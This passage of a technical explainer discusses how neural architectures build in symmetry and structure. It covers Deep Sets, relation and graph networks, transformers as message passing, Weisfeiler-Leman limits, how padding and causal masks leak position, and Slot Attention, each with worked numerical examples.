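A multilayer perceptron has to receive objects in some order, and in the worst case it has to learn the answer for each order separately. Ten planets can be ordered in 10!, or 3,628,800, ways, and eleven in 39,916,800. Sorting the planets by mass would give a standard order, but if two planets have nearly equal masses, a tiny change in one mass can swap their places and change many inputs at once.

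### Adding up the entities

A better remedy is to describe each planet separately and add up the descriptions, since a sum does not depend on order. In *Deep Sets*, Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017) studied networks of the form ρ(Σ φ(x)). The function φ turns each element of a set into a vector, and ρ computes the answer from the sum of the vectors. To find the centre of mass of planets on a line, φ could turn a planet of mass m at position x into the pair (m, mx). A planet of mass 1 at position 0 and a planet of mass 3 at position 4 give (1, 0) + (3, 12) = (4, 12). ρ would then divide 12 by 4 to get the centre of mass, 3.

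Adding vectors caused the binding problem because the codes for the red square and the blue circle were themselves sums of separate features. Here φ receives the whole object, so it can give a red square a code of its own. Zaheer and colleagues proved that if the possible elements can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the sum need not lose any information, and every order-invariant function has the form ρ(Σ φ(x)). For example, let φ turn element number n into 10⁻ⁿ. Elements 1, 3 and 4 then add up to 0.1011, and the positions of the ones identify the set.

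Real numbers are harder because they can't all be numbered in this way. Zaheer and colleagues proved the result only for sets of a fixed size and conjectured that it held in general. *On Deep Set Learning and the Choice of Aggregations* (2019) reports that some invariant functions have no such form. But a sum of p features is enough for continuous functions of at most p numbers. With two numbers, the features can be each number and its square. For example, 1 and 3 give the sums 4 and 10, and no other pair does.

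These theorems concern which functions a network can represent, but they do not guarantee that φ and ρ are easy to learn. With the decimal code, ρ would have to compute the entire function from the code.

Zaheer and colleagues also worked out when a single layer is permutation equivariant. For M objects described by one number each, an ordinary layer has M × M weights. For the layer to be equivariant, all the weights from an object to itself must be equal, and so must all the weights between different objects. A layer for ten objects then has two separate weights instead of 100.

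"Deep Sets" describes an experiment in which a network learned to add up digits from 100,000 sets of at most ten digits, given only each set's total. The network was then tested on up to 100 typed digits or 50 images of handwritten ones, and it generalized much better than recurrent networks of similar size. With images, most of the remaining error came from misreading single digits. At 1 per cent error per digit, the chance of at least one mistake among 50 is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent, which is close to the observed rate. The task suited the architecture unusually well because addition was already built into the network. When the architecture was used to recognize 40 kinds of three-dimensional object from 5,000 surface points, it reached 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 95.5 per cent for the best existing method.

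### How many examples a symmetry saves

The figure of 3,628,800 is a worst case, and the actual saving depends on what else the learner assumes. Suppose each of ten balls is red or blue, and the task is to learn a yes-or-no rule about the colours. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists of colours. If order does not matter, the rule can depend only on the number of red balls, which leaves 11 cases.

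A standard result in learning theory uses this count to calculate how many examples are enough for learning. Suppose a learner has N candidate rules, one of which is correct, and picks any rule that fits all its examples. Then (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε random examples are enough to keep its error below ε with probability 1 − δ. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ yes-or-no rules for 1,024 lists and 2¹¹ for 11 cases. For an error below 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives 7,128 examples without the symmetry and 107 with it.

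The reduction is about 67-fold rather than 10!-fold because swapping two red balls does not produce a new list. If each ball could be any of ten colours, there would be 10 billion lists but only 92,378 combinations, a ratio of about 108,000. As the number of possible colours grows, the ratio approaches 10!.

These calculations assume a learner that considers every possible rule. A learner restricted to weighted sums of ten numbers has only ten weights to find, so ten examples without noise are normally enough. Order-invariance makes the ten weights equal, so one example is enough, and the symmetry reduces the number of examples needed only tenfold. Real networks have many other inductive biases, so they gain far less from order-invariance than the n! argument implies.

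A designer can also get much of the saving in data without changing the architecture, by shuffling the elements within each training example and keeping its label. The shuffled copies require more computation but no new data. A perceptron trained this way may become nearly order-invariant, though exact invariance isn't guaranteed. This weakens the claim that a network needs the built-in symmetry in practice, at least where computing power is plentiful.

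More data cannot fix an architecture that assumes the wrong symmetry. For example, an order-invariant network cannot learn to give the colour of the first ball on a list, however many examples it is trained on.

### One function for every pair

Many tasks, such as finding the greatest distance between any two planets, require comparing entities. A Deep Sets network could do this in principle, but ρ would have to recover all the positions from the sum and then compare them.

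Raposo, Santoro and colleagues (2017), in *Discovering objects and their relations from entangled scene representations*, compared three designs. A function of the entire scene has to learn which numbers describe the same object. A function applied to one object at a time avoids this problem but cannot compare objects. They therefore chose what they called a relation network, which applies a function g to every pair of objects, adds up the results and passes the sum to a second function f, giving f(Σᵢⱼ g(oᵢ, oⱼ)).

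Raposo and colleagues accepted that, in principle, a large enough ordinary network with enough training data should be able to match their design. But they argued that in practice such a network would have to learn both the order-invariance and the relations, which soon becomes infeasible as objects are added. In *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017) wrote that for n objects, a perceptron has to learn the same function n² times, once for each pairing, which means 100 copies for ten objects.

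Sharing helps, but its benefit is easy to overstate. In the scene of four connected balls, Battaglia and colleagues counted twelve examples of one ball pulling on another, but someone who films the balls can measure only four accelerations, each the combined effect of three pulls. A network trained on the film therefore has no separate label for each pull, and needs scenes with different arrangements to tell the pulls apart.

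Computing every pair also takes much more computation as the number of bodies grows. If each of ten planets has two moons, there are 30 bodies and 30 × 29 = 870 directed pairs. Moons of different planets hardly affect one another, and leaving out those pairs reduces the number to 510. The remaining pairs form a *graph*, a set of nodes (here the bodies) connected by edges (here the pulls that matter). Each body's new state is still f(xᵢ, Σⱼ g(xᵢ, xⱼ)), but the sum now includes only the bodies j with an edge to i.

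### The graph network block

Battaglia and colleagues generalized this formula into the *graph network block*, which takes a graph and returns one with the same nodes and edges but new attributes. Each node has an attribute vector v. Each edge has an attribute vector e and runs from a sender node to a receiver node. A global attribute u describes a property of the whole system, such as the gravity acting on it.

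The block has three update functions: φᵉ for edges, φᵛ for nodes and φᵘ for the global attribute. It also has three aggregation functions. One combines the edges arriving at each node, another combines all the edges in the graph, and the third combines all the nodes. Each aggregation function must accept any number of inputs and give the same result whatever their order, as a sum, an average or a maximum does.

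Three balls on a line can illustrate one pass through the block. Balls A, B and C are at rest at positions 0, 1 and 3, and each has mass 1. A spring of strength 1 joins A and B, and one of strength 2 joins B and C. The springs have zero natural length, so each pulls with a force equal to its strength times its current length. Each spring pulls on both of its ends, so the graph represents it as two directed edges.

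1. **Update the edges.** φᵉ receives the edge's attribute, its receiver, its sender and u. Here it multiplies the spring's strength by the sender's position minus the receiver's. The pull of B on A is 1, of A on B −1, of C on B 4, and of B on C −4.
2. **Combine the edges at each node.** The total forces are 1 on A, −1 + 4 = 3 on B, and −4 on C.
3. **Update the nodes.** φᵛ receives this total, the node's old attributes and u. After 0.1 units of time the velocities are 0.1, 0.3 and −0.4, and the positions are about 0.01, 1.03 and 2.96.
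4. **Combine all the edges.** The forces sum to zero, as Newton's third law requires.
5. **Combine all the nodes.** The total momentum is 0.1 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.
6. **Update the global attribute.** φᵘ receives both totals and the old u. If u records the momentum of the whole system, it stays at zero.

Now add a fourth ball, D, at position 4 in the original arrangement, and join it to C with a spring of strength 2. The graph gains one node and two edges, and the same functions apply to them:

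| Ball | Position | Force with three balls | Force with four balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 3 | −4 | −2 |
| D | 4 | – | −2 |

The forces still sum to zero. A perceptron built for three balls has no inputs for D at all.

In a trained graph network, the update functions are usually small perceptrons, which have to learn the spring law from examples. The architecture guarantees that the network applies the same function to the new spring as to the old ones, but not that the function is correct. If the training springs were never longer than 2, the learned function could be badly wrong for a spring of length 50.

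Each pass through a graph network block moves information along one edge. If nodes A, B, C and D are connected in a chain, D affects C in the first pass, B in the second and A in the third. Stacking blocks therefore lets distant nodes influence one another, a procedure known as *message passing*.

### Special cases

Several earlier architectures are graph network blocks with parts left out. One is the interaction network, which Battaglia, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Interaction Networks for Learning about Objects, Relations and Physics*.

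| Architecture | Edge update | Node update | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sets | None | φ applied to each element | ρ of the sum over nodes |
| Relation network | g applied to every pair | None | f of the sum over edges |
| Interaction network | Effect of the sender on the receiver | New state from old state, outside forces and summed effects | A new state for each node |
| Self-attention | A weight from the pair and a value from the sender | New vector from the weighted average of values | A new vector for each token |

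Self-attention fits the graph network scheme if every token is a node with an edge from every token, including itself. The edge update computes a score from the receiver's query and the sender's key, and also computes the sender's value. The aggregation step averages the values, weighted by the softmax of the scores. Using several heads is like having several types of edge, each with its own learned weights.

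This edge function is narrower than the one in a relation network, because the pair determines only the weight on the value, and the value itself depends only on the sender. Attention also averages messages, whereas the spring example adds them. If a second, identical spring pulls on a ball from the same place, the force doubles, but the average of two identical messages is the same as one of them. A transformer can recover the difference, because each token also attends to itself and an extra neighbour leaves less weight for the token's own value, but it must learn to do this, whereas a sum does it automatically.

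### Early experiments

Three studies from 2016 to 2018 supplied much of the early evidence for these designs. Peter Battaglia was an author of all three.

Battaglia, Pascanu and colleagues tested the interaction network on simulated bodies under gravity, balls bouncing in a box, and strings of masses falling onto a fixed disc. The network received the state of every object and a list of relations, and predicted each object's velocity one time step later. They trained it on a million such steps. The table gives the mean squared error on new scenes. "Unchanged velocity" means predicting that every object keeps its current velocity.

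| System | Unchanged velocity | Perceptron | Interaction network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bodies under gravity | 82 | 79 | 0.25 |
| 6 bouncing balls | 0.074 | 0.072 | 0.0020 |
| String of 15 masses | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.0011 |

The network trained on six bodies also worked on scenes with three or twelve. On three bodies its error was 0.052, lower than the 0.21 of a network trained on three bodies. This makes sense if it learned a general law of attraction, since a six-body scene provides 30 directed interactions to learn from and a three-body scene only six. On twelve bodies its error was 7.8, compared with 5.2 for a network trained on twelve bodies and 166 for a baseline that assumes velocities don't change.

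The comparison with the perceptron is less informative than the size of the gap suggests. The perceptron's predictions were hardly better than assuming unchanged velocities, so it had learned almost nothing about the interactions, and the result does not show how much more data it would have needed. The interaction network also had the advantage of receiving differences between positions rather than the positions, so shifting the whole scene sideways could not change its predictions. Some of the gap may be due to this symmetry rather than to objects and relations.

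Santoro and colleagues applied relation networks to CLEVR, a set of computer-generated images of simple solids with questions such as "Is the cube the same material as the cylinder?" A convolutional network turned each image into a grid of vectors, and the relation network treated every cell of the grid as an object. It answered 95.5 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 92.6 per cent for people and 68.5 per cent for the best earlier model trained on the same information. When Santoro and colleagues tuned and retrained the earlier model, it reached 76.6 per cent, so better training accounted for about 8 of the 27 points between the two models.

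A simpler test used six coloured squares and circles per image. On questions about one shape, the relation network and a convolutional network followed by a perceptron both scored above 94 per cent. On questions about relations, the relation network stayed above 94 per cent, while the perceptron version reached only 63 per cent. On questions about the shape of the object nearest to or farthest from another, the perceptron version was right 52.3 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing between square and circle. The perceptron version had more weights, so size does not explain the gap, though both networks learned from fewer than 10,000 images.

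These results are evidence for sharing one function across pairs, but not for dividing the image into objects. A grid cell could contain half a cube, two spheres or a patch of background. The relation network did well anyway, because training shaped the convolutional layers to put useful information in each cell.

*Relational inductive bias for physical construction in humans and machines* (Hamrick, Allen and colleagues, 2018) studied decisions rather than predictions. Players saw an unstable tower of two to ten blocks and could glue pairs of blocks together before gravity took effect. They lost a point for each use of glue, gained one for each block that stayed in place, and got ten more for a stable tower with the least possible glue. Over 135 towers, 25 people averaged 900 of a possible 1,977 points.

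Hamrick and colleagues trained three kinds of network to play by trial and error. A graph network with an edge between every pair of blocks scored 884 points more than perceptrons did, and people's average score fell between the two. A graph network with edges only between touching blocks scored 183 points more than the fully connected one. Part of this gain arose because glue works only between touching blocks. The fully connected network wasted 31 per cent of its moves on pairs that were not touching, which the other network could not choose.

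The perceptrons were at a further disadvantage, because each could handle only one tower size. Hamrick and colleagues trained nine of them on 100,000 towers each, while the graph networks learned from all 900,000. When they trained a single perceptron on all sizes by filling the unused inputs with zeros, it averaged only 78 points. The ability to learn across sizes is an advantage of the architecture, but it means the 884 points do not measure the benefit of relational structure with equal data.

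When 7-block and 10-block towers were left out of training, the network with contact edges lost no detectable performance on either. The fully connected network handled 7-block towers, a size between those it had trained on. On 10-block towers its score fell by 0.44, on a scale where 0 is the score for doing nothing and 1 is the best possible. Sharing a function across pairs was therefore not enough to generalize to larger towers, and the difference came from specifying which pairs mattered.

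### The transformer as a fully connected graph network

The fully connected design nevertheless came to dominate. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, derives the transformer's equations step by step from message passing, and *X-LogSMask* (2026) states as a theorem that a standard transformer encoder layer performs one step of message passing on a complete graph.

Both sides of the dispute can therefore cite the transformer's success as support. Supporters of relational structure can point out that the transformer computes over separate entities, applies the same function to every pair and ignores order unless positions are supplied. These are substantial constraints. To let 196 image patches, each described by d numbers, influence one another, a fully connected layer would need 196² × d² = 38,416d² weights. An attention layer's query, key and value matrices together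 have 3d², nearly 13,000 times fewer.

Sutton's side can reply that a complete graph contains no information about which entities are related, and that nobody told the model what the objects are. *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* (2025) replaces a hand-designed graph with a transformer that learns which tokens should influence which, so the designer only has to decide how to divide the input into tokens.

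Each side is right about a different part of the architecture. The transformer has shared pairwise computation built in, but it learns the pattern of relations from data, and its tokens need not be objects. Its success is evidence against both the view that networks should have no relational structure and the view that a designer must supply the objects and the graph.

Attention is also popular partly because it suits current hardware. It consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, which current chips perform efficiently, while message passing on a sparse graph requires looking up each node's neighbours and gathering their messages. Joshi notes that graph networks are typically orders of magnitude slower to train as a result, and describes transformers as graph networks that are winning the "hardware lottery". Sparse graph networks might have done better on different chips.

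Sparse graphs also have weaknesses, and *A Survey of Graph Transformers* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) names two. In *over-smoothing*, repeated averaging makes connected nodes alike. For example, if two connected nodes hold 0 and 10 and each takes the average of both, they both hold 5 after one step. In *over-squashing*, a node has to fit too much information into one vector. If every node passes on messages from three others, then after ten steps a node's vector has to hold information from 3¹⁰ = 59,049 nodes.

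Graph transformers are meant to combine the strengths of both designs. They keep attention between all nodes but add information about the graph, for example by making each edge a token, encoding each node's position in the graph, or adjusting the attention weights based on the graph. This makes the graph a soft inductive bias, which training can override.

### Nodes that look alike

Ignoring order prevents the network from distinguishing some graphs whose nodes have identical attributes. For example, six identical nodes can be connected as two separate triangles or as one hexagon. In both graphs, every node has two neighbours and receives the same two messages in the first pass, so all six nodes get the same new vector. The same thing happens in every later pass. The sums over nodes and edges are also equal, so the network gives the same output for both graphs, however long it trains.

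In 1968, Boris Weisfeiler and Andrei Leman described a procedure for comparing two graphs that shows how far this problem extends. Every node in both graphs starts with the same colour. In each round, two nodes get the same new colour only if they had the same old colour and their neighbours had the same colours in the same numbers. When the grouping stops changing, the procedure compares how many nodes of each colour the two graphs have.

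In a chain of six nodes, the ends have one neighbour and the others have two, so the first round of the Weisfeiler-Leman test gives them different colours. In the triangles and the hexagon, every node has two neighbours, so all the nodes keep the same colour. As *Empowering GNNs via Edge-Aware Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm* (2022) explains, if this test cannot tell two graphs apart, message passing cannot either. Nodes with the same colour have received the same inputs at every step, so the same function gives them the same output. A message-passing network can match the test only if its functions keep different collections of neighbours distinct. Averaging does not, since one red and one blue neighbour have the same average as two of each.

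Numbering the nodes removes the limit. If nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, node 1 can receive the information that its neighbours 2 and 3 are connected. In a hexagon, a node's two neighbours are never connected. But the numbers are arbitrary, which brings back the ordering problem. Six nodes have 720 possible numberings, and a network that uses the numbers may give different answers for the same graph, so it has to learn that all 720 are equivalent.

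A compromise is to give nodes random labels and draw new ones each time, so that no numbering is favoured on average. *Graph Positional and Structural Encoder* (2023) tested this on two ten-node graphs, one with two hexagons sharing an edge and the other with two pentagons joined by an edge. Its network encoded both graphs identically when all nodes had the same features, but the encodings formed two separate groups when the features were random.

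*The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes* (2026) proves that no fixed number of random colours is enough to match a stronger version of the Weisfeiler-Leman test that colours pairs of nodes instead of single nodes. For each connected pair, the stronger test checks how every third node is connected to both, so it detects triangles directly. It also takes more computation, since six nodes have 36 ordered pairs and each must be compared with every node.

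Transformers can get past the limit in a similar way. *Pure Transformers are Powerful Graph Learners* (2022) turns every node and every edge into a token and adds codes that identify which nodes each edge connects. With suitable codes, the transformer can distinguish more graphs than any message-passing network. The computation grows with the square of the number of nodes and edges combined, and the codes again break the symmetry.

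This limit affects one of the senses of identity described earlier. Marcus's perceptron could not distinguish one horse from two identical ones. A graph network can, because it has a separate node for each horse and the sum over two nodes differs from the sum over one. But it cannot single out either horse if their nodes have the same attributes and connections, because equivariance forces the nodes' outputs to remain equal. In most physical scenes, including position among the attributes is enough to tell two objects apart, because they cannot be in the same place at once.

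## Position: where something is

A network can use position to distinguish two identical objects only if it has access to their positions. Trained convolutional and self-attention networks often represent positions that nobody supplied, even though both architectures seem to exclude this information. A convolutional layer applies the same filter everywhere, so it should detect what is in an image but not where. Self-attention treats its tokens as an unordered set.

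### How the border gives position away

Take a one-dimensional image, a row of seven pixels that all have the value 1, and a filter that adds each pixel to its two neighbours. Every complete window contains three 1s, so every output is 3, and nothing distinguishes one place from another. But each end pixel lacks a neighbour. A designer can skip the two end pixels, which shortens the row to five, or add a zero beyond each end so that the row keeps its length. The second option, *zero padding*, is very common. Applying the filter three times with zero padding gives:

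| Layer | Output |
|---|---|
| Input | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| First | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 |
| Second | 5, 8, 9, 9, 9, 8, 5 |
| Third | 13, 22, 26, 27, 26, 22, 13 |

By the third layer, each pixel's distance from the nearest end can be read from its value, although the image was blank. This filter treats left and right alike, but one that adds each pixel only to its left neighbour gives 1 at the left end and 2 everywhere else. Without padding, three layers of the first filter would produce five 3s, then three 9s, then a single 27, so the values within each layer would not depend on position.

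### Reading position from trained networks

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested whether real networks contain such information by training a small probe on the activations of two frozen image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet-152. The probe had to produce the same target picture for every photograph, so the photograph's content did not help. They tried targets that brightened steadily from left to right or from top to bottom, had a bright centre, or consisted of stripes. The probe was a single convolutional layer without padding, so it could not get position information from its own padding. The scores are rank correlations between the probe's output and the target, where 1 is a perfect match in order and 0 is no relation.

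| Target | Probe on the raw photograph | VGG16 | ResNet-152 | VGG16, padding removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| Bright centre | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Horizontal stripes | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.01 |

ResNet-152's left-to-right score was 0.99 on a plain white image, so the position information did not come from objects in the picture. Deeper layers also held more of this information. In VGG16, the score rose from 0.10 at the first of five stages to 0.66 at the last, as expected if position information spreads inward from the border.

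The last column of the table is weaker evidence, because removing the padding from a network trained with it may do other damage. Islam, Jia and Bruce therefore also trained networks from scratch to label every pixel of an image, and the score fell from 23.1 per cent with padding to 12.3 without. But leaving out padding also shrinks the grid of activations. A follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), measured how much this matters. On a simpler labelling task with a black background, an unpadded network scored 9.2 per cent. With its grid stretched back to full size, it scored 61.9 per cent, close to a padded network's 64.1. On a white background, a gap of nine points remained.

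The follow-up also compared types of padding by training a five-layer network with each. The left-to-right score was 0.41 with zeros, 0.30 with pixels copied from the opposite edge, 0.21 with a mirror image of the nearby pixels and 0.20 with no padding. Zero padding did slightly better than mirrored padding near the edges of street scenes, where the sky is usually above the road, but worse at recognizing textures, which look the same anywhere. On textures, a ResNet-50 reached 81.7 per cent with zeros and 85.0 per cent with mirrored padding.

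### The dispute over the measurements

Lin, Lee and colleagues (2022) challenged these scores in *Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features*. They trained five copies of each network and applied the same kind of probe, with the bright centre as its target. ResNet-50 averaged 0.33 with zero padding and 0.29 with mirrored padding, but the standard deviations across runs were 0.20 and 0.18, much larger than the difference between the paddings. The scores varied about as much when they retrained the probe on one unchanged network. VGG-19 with zero padding averaged 0.14, far below the 0.81 reported for the similar VGG16 in 2020.

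Lin and colleagues proposed a measure that needs no probe. They cropped pictures out of 480 large satellite images and ran each crop through a network twice, once with ordinary padding and once with the real surrounding pixels instead. Averaging the difference between the two runs over many images cancels the effects of content and leaves the pattern that padding adds. In VGG-19 with zero padding, the strength of this pattern relative to the normal variation in activations rose from 0.07 before training to 1.23 after. It reached 1.20 with mirrored padding, and 1.24 even with padding of random values that resembled the nearby pixels.

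The better measure thus supports the claim that position information enters from the border, but not the claim that zeros are special. It can't show whether networks without padding get position information in some other way, because its value for those networks is zero by definition.

Another experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests that networks do use absolute position. It repeats a test by Osman Semih Kayhan and Jan van Gemert, in which a network must say whether a red square is to the left or right of a green one. During training, every pair with one answer was in the upper half of the image and every pair with the other answer was in the lower half. On a grey background, a network with zero padding was always right when the test images followed this pattern, but only 5 per cent of the time when the halves were swapped, because it had learned to use height instead of the relation between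 the squares. A network without padding scored 30 per cent after the swap, which is also worse than guessing. Lin and colleagues attribute this to later layers that receive information from the whole image.

### Coordinates that convolutions fail to learn

These networks encoded position roughly, but convolutional networks can fail at tasks that require exact coordinates. Liu, Lehman and colleagues (2018), in *An intriguing failing of convolutional neural networks and the CoordConv solution*, gave networks a pair of coordinates and trained them to light up the corresponding pixel in a 64-by-64 image. After more than an hour of training on a random 80 per cent of the only 3,136 possible positions, the best convolutional network got 86 per cent of the rest right. When one quarter of the image was left out of training and used for testing, convolutional networks got almost none of the positions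 right.

The proposed remedy, CoordConv, gives the filter two extra numbers at every pixel, its row and its column. A network with one such layer got every position right in both tests, after 10 to 20 seconds of training and with about 7,500 weights instead of 200,000. A network can still learn to ignore position, because the layer becomes an ordinary convolution if training sets the weights on the two extra numbers to zero.

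The two sets of results are compatible because the tasks require different degrees of precision. A high rank correlation requires only that the probe's output increase in roughly the right order, and the probe of Islam, Jia and Bruce read a 28-by-28 grid, with each cell covering 8 by 8 pixels of the photograph. Lighting up the right pixel allows no error. Supplied coordinates also follow the same pattern into the missing quarter, whereas a network that has to construct its own has no training signal there.

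How much this matters depends on the task. Liu, Lehman and colleagues found that CoordConv improved the overlap between predicted and true boxes by 24 per cent when a network had to locate handwritten digits. For photograph classification, where the object's location hardly matters, accuracy rose by 0.04 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

### Why attention needs a cue for order

We can prove that self-attention has no information about position. Let the rows of a matrix X be the tokens, and let P be a matrix that puts the rows in a different order. The layer multiplies every token by the same learned matrices, so if X has queries Q, keys K and values V, then PX has queries PQ, keys PK and values PV. The scores become PQ(PK)ᵀ = P(QKᵀ)Pᵀ, which reorders the rows and columns of the old scores. The softmax is applied to each row separately, and reordering the entries of a row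 reorders its outputs in the same way, so the old attention weights A become PAPᵀ. Because PᵀP is the identity matrix, the output is PAPᵀPV = PAV, which is the old output in the new order.

The other parts of a transformer process each token separately, so the result holds for any number of layers and any weights. A model that fills in the blank in "the dog bit the ___" would make the same prediction if the other words were shuffled.

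Models that generate text, such as the GPT series, learn to predict each token from the ones before it, so a *causal mask* blocks attention to later tokens. With this mask, "dog" can attend only to itself in "dog bites man" but to all three words in "man bites dog", so the two orders produce different vectors.

Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that a single layer with a causal mask can compute exact positions. Their construction works as follows:

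1. Every token's vector has a 1 in its first place. The second place holds a 1 for a special token that starts every text, and a 0 for all others.
2. The keys copy only the first place, so they are all identical and every score is the same. At position t, the softmax divides the weight equally among t tokens, giving each 1/t.
3. The values copy the second place, so the output is (1 + 0 + … + 0)/t = 1/t.
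4. The small perceptron that follows the attention step converts 1/t into t.

Later layers can then compute distances. If the token at position t has the query (1, −t) and the token at position i has the key (i, 1), their dot product is i − t, so nearer tokens get higher scores.

But the signal weakens later in the text. The value of 1/t changes by about 0.009 between positions 10 and 11, but by only 0.000001 between positions 1,000 and 1,001.

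### Language models without position codes

Training still has to find such weights. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained models with and without position codes. The table gives each model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the missing token. Lower is better, and a model that considered ten tokens equally likely would score 10. The first results column is for models with 1.3 billion weights and a causal mask, and the second is for models that fill in blanks and have no causal mask.

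| Position code | Predicting the next token | Filling in blanks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.10 | 147.18 |
| A learned vector for each position | 13.05 | 4.06 |
| Fixed vectors made of sine waves | 12.93 | 4.07 |
| ALiBi, a penalty that grows with distance | 12.51 | 4.00 |

The contrast between the columns is strong evidence that the mask supplies the information about order. Explicit position codes still helped a little in the first column, and more in small models. A model with 125 million weights had a perplexity of 22.15 without codes and 19.94 with ALiBi.

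A probe could not read position from the input to the model without codes, but by the middle layers it could do so about as well as in the model with learned vectors. The probe's predictions became less precise later in the text, as expected from the shrinking steps of 1/t. The model also used word order. When Haviv and colleagues shuffled the tokens before a given one, the average error in predicting it rose from about 4 to about 11.

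Trained models may not count tokens the way the proof describes. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that attention in their models without position codes most resembled attention in models with codes for the distance between tokens. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) attributes the position information to similarity between the vectors of nearby tokens. A causal mask alone can create this similarity, because averages over the first 100 and the first 101 tokens have 100 tokens in common.

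### Texts longer than the training texts

Training only on texts of 2,000 tokens never involves a code for position 3,000, so a model without position codes might work better on longer texts. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained small models on ten tasks, including copying, sorting and addition. In most tasks, the training examples had lengths of up to 20 and the test examples had lengths of up to 40. Models without codes ranked best overall, and models with *rotary* codes were among the worst. Rotary codes, a popular method, rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so that their dot product depends on the distance between them.

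In a larger language model the advantage was small. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding*, trained models with 1.1 billion weights on texts of 2,048 tokens. The model without position codes worked on texts about 20 per cent longer than that, compared with 10 per cent for rotary codes. At 4,000 tokens, the perplexity of the model without codes on a collection of books rose from 14.6 to 327. This failure coincided with attention spreading almost evenly over the tokens. Multiplying all attention scores by 1.2 concentrated attention again and reduced the perplexity to 16.0, but the model still failed at 8,000 tokens.

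Wang and colleagues then tuned a separate multiplier for each of the model's 704 attention heads, which gave a perplexity of 30.4 at 16,000 tokens. YaRN, an existing method for rescaling rotary codes, gave 17.1 without further training. Supplied codes failed sooner but were easier to repair, because an engineer knows where they are and can adjust them directly.

Recent large models combine both approaches. Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, list Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 among the models whose full-attention layers have no position codes. They also list iRoPE, the design of Meta's 2025 Llama 4 models, which has rotary codes in only some layers. None of these models relies on the causal mask alone for order. Kimi K3's other layers use linear attention, which needs less computation and keeps a running summary of the text. Liu, He and Qiu argue that the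 gates in such layers favour some positions over others.

In experiments with models of up to a billion weights, combining rotary attention with attention without position codes worked better than rotary attention alone, both at the lengths seen in training and on longer texts. The best ratio was usually three parts rotary to one part without codes, and a larger share without codes made the models worse on long texts. The part without codes mainly found relevant tokens anywhere in the text, while the rotary part reduced noise.

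Explicit position codes are therefore useful, but not necessary where something else breaks the symmetry, as the image border and the causal mask do. Without any such cue, more training cannot help, because the proof for self-attention holds for all weights. Networks can recover position from these cues because the border is in the same place in every image and the mask always hides what comes later. But the outline of an object is different in every photograph, so a network has no such fixed cue for working out which patches belong together.

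## Belonging: which parts make up one object

A vision transformer receives a photograph of a mug on a plate as a grid of patches, and nothing in the grid marks which patches show the mug. In 2018 Battaglia and colleagues had no reliable way to turn such a grid into a set of objects. A designer can add a mechanism that forces the network to divide the image into objects, or rely on the network to learn which patches go together because this helps with its training task.

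### How Slot Attention works

The best-known mechanism is Slot Attention, which Francesco Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020. It condenses many patch vectors into a few slots, ideally one for each object. Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026), in *When Slots Compete*, describe it as a learned form of soft k-means, a clustering method that alternates between assigning points to clusters and moving each cluster's centre to the average of its points. It works as follows:

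1. The network draws a starting vector for each slot at random from a learned bell-shaped distribution.
2. Learned matrices turn each slot into a query, and each patch into a key and a value. A patch's score for a slot is the dot product of key and query, divided by √d.
3. For each patch, a softmax over the slots turns the scores into shares that sum to one.
4. Each slot takes the average of the patches' values, weighted by its shares.
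5. A small recurrent network and a perceptron combine this average with the slot's old vector. The process then returns to step 2, typically for three rounds in all.

In Slot Attention, slots compete for patches because the softmax runs over the slots. If one slot takes 0.9 of a patch's weight, the others share the remaining 0.1. Ordinary self-attention applies the softmax over the patches instead, so two tokens can both give all their weight to the same patch.

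This example has two slots and four patches. The two numbers in each patch's vector measure how blue and how white the patch is. A blue mug covers the patches (4, 0) and (3, 1), and a white plate covers (1, 3) and (0, 4). The slots start almost alike, with slot A at (0.6, 0.4) and slot B at (0.4, 0.6). To keep the arithmetic short, the example uses the vectors themselves as queries, keys and values, leaves out the division by √d, and replaces each slot with its new average.

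The patch (4, 0) scores 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 with slot A and 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 with slot B. The softmax gives slot A a share of e^2.4/(e^2.4 + e^1.6) = 0.69, which leaves 0.31 for slot B. Slot A's shares of the four patches add up to 2, so its new vector is the sum of the patches weighted by those shares, divided by 2.

| Round | A's share of (4, 0) | of (3, 1) | of (1, 3) | of (0, 4) | New slot A | New slot B |
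|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.31 | (2.48, 1.52) | (1.52, 2.48) |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.02 | (3.33, 0.67) | (0.67, 3.33) |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | (3.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 3.50) |

Slot A ends at the average of the two mug patches and slot B at the average of the two plate patches. This only happens if the slots start at different points. If both started at (0.5, 0.5), each would take half of every patch, move to (2, 2), and stay equal to the other in every later round, like the identical nodes of a graph network.

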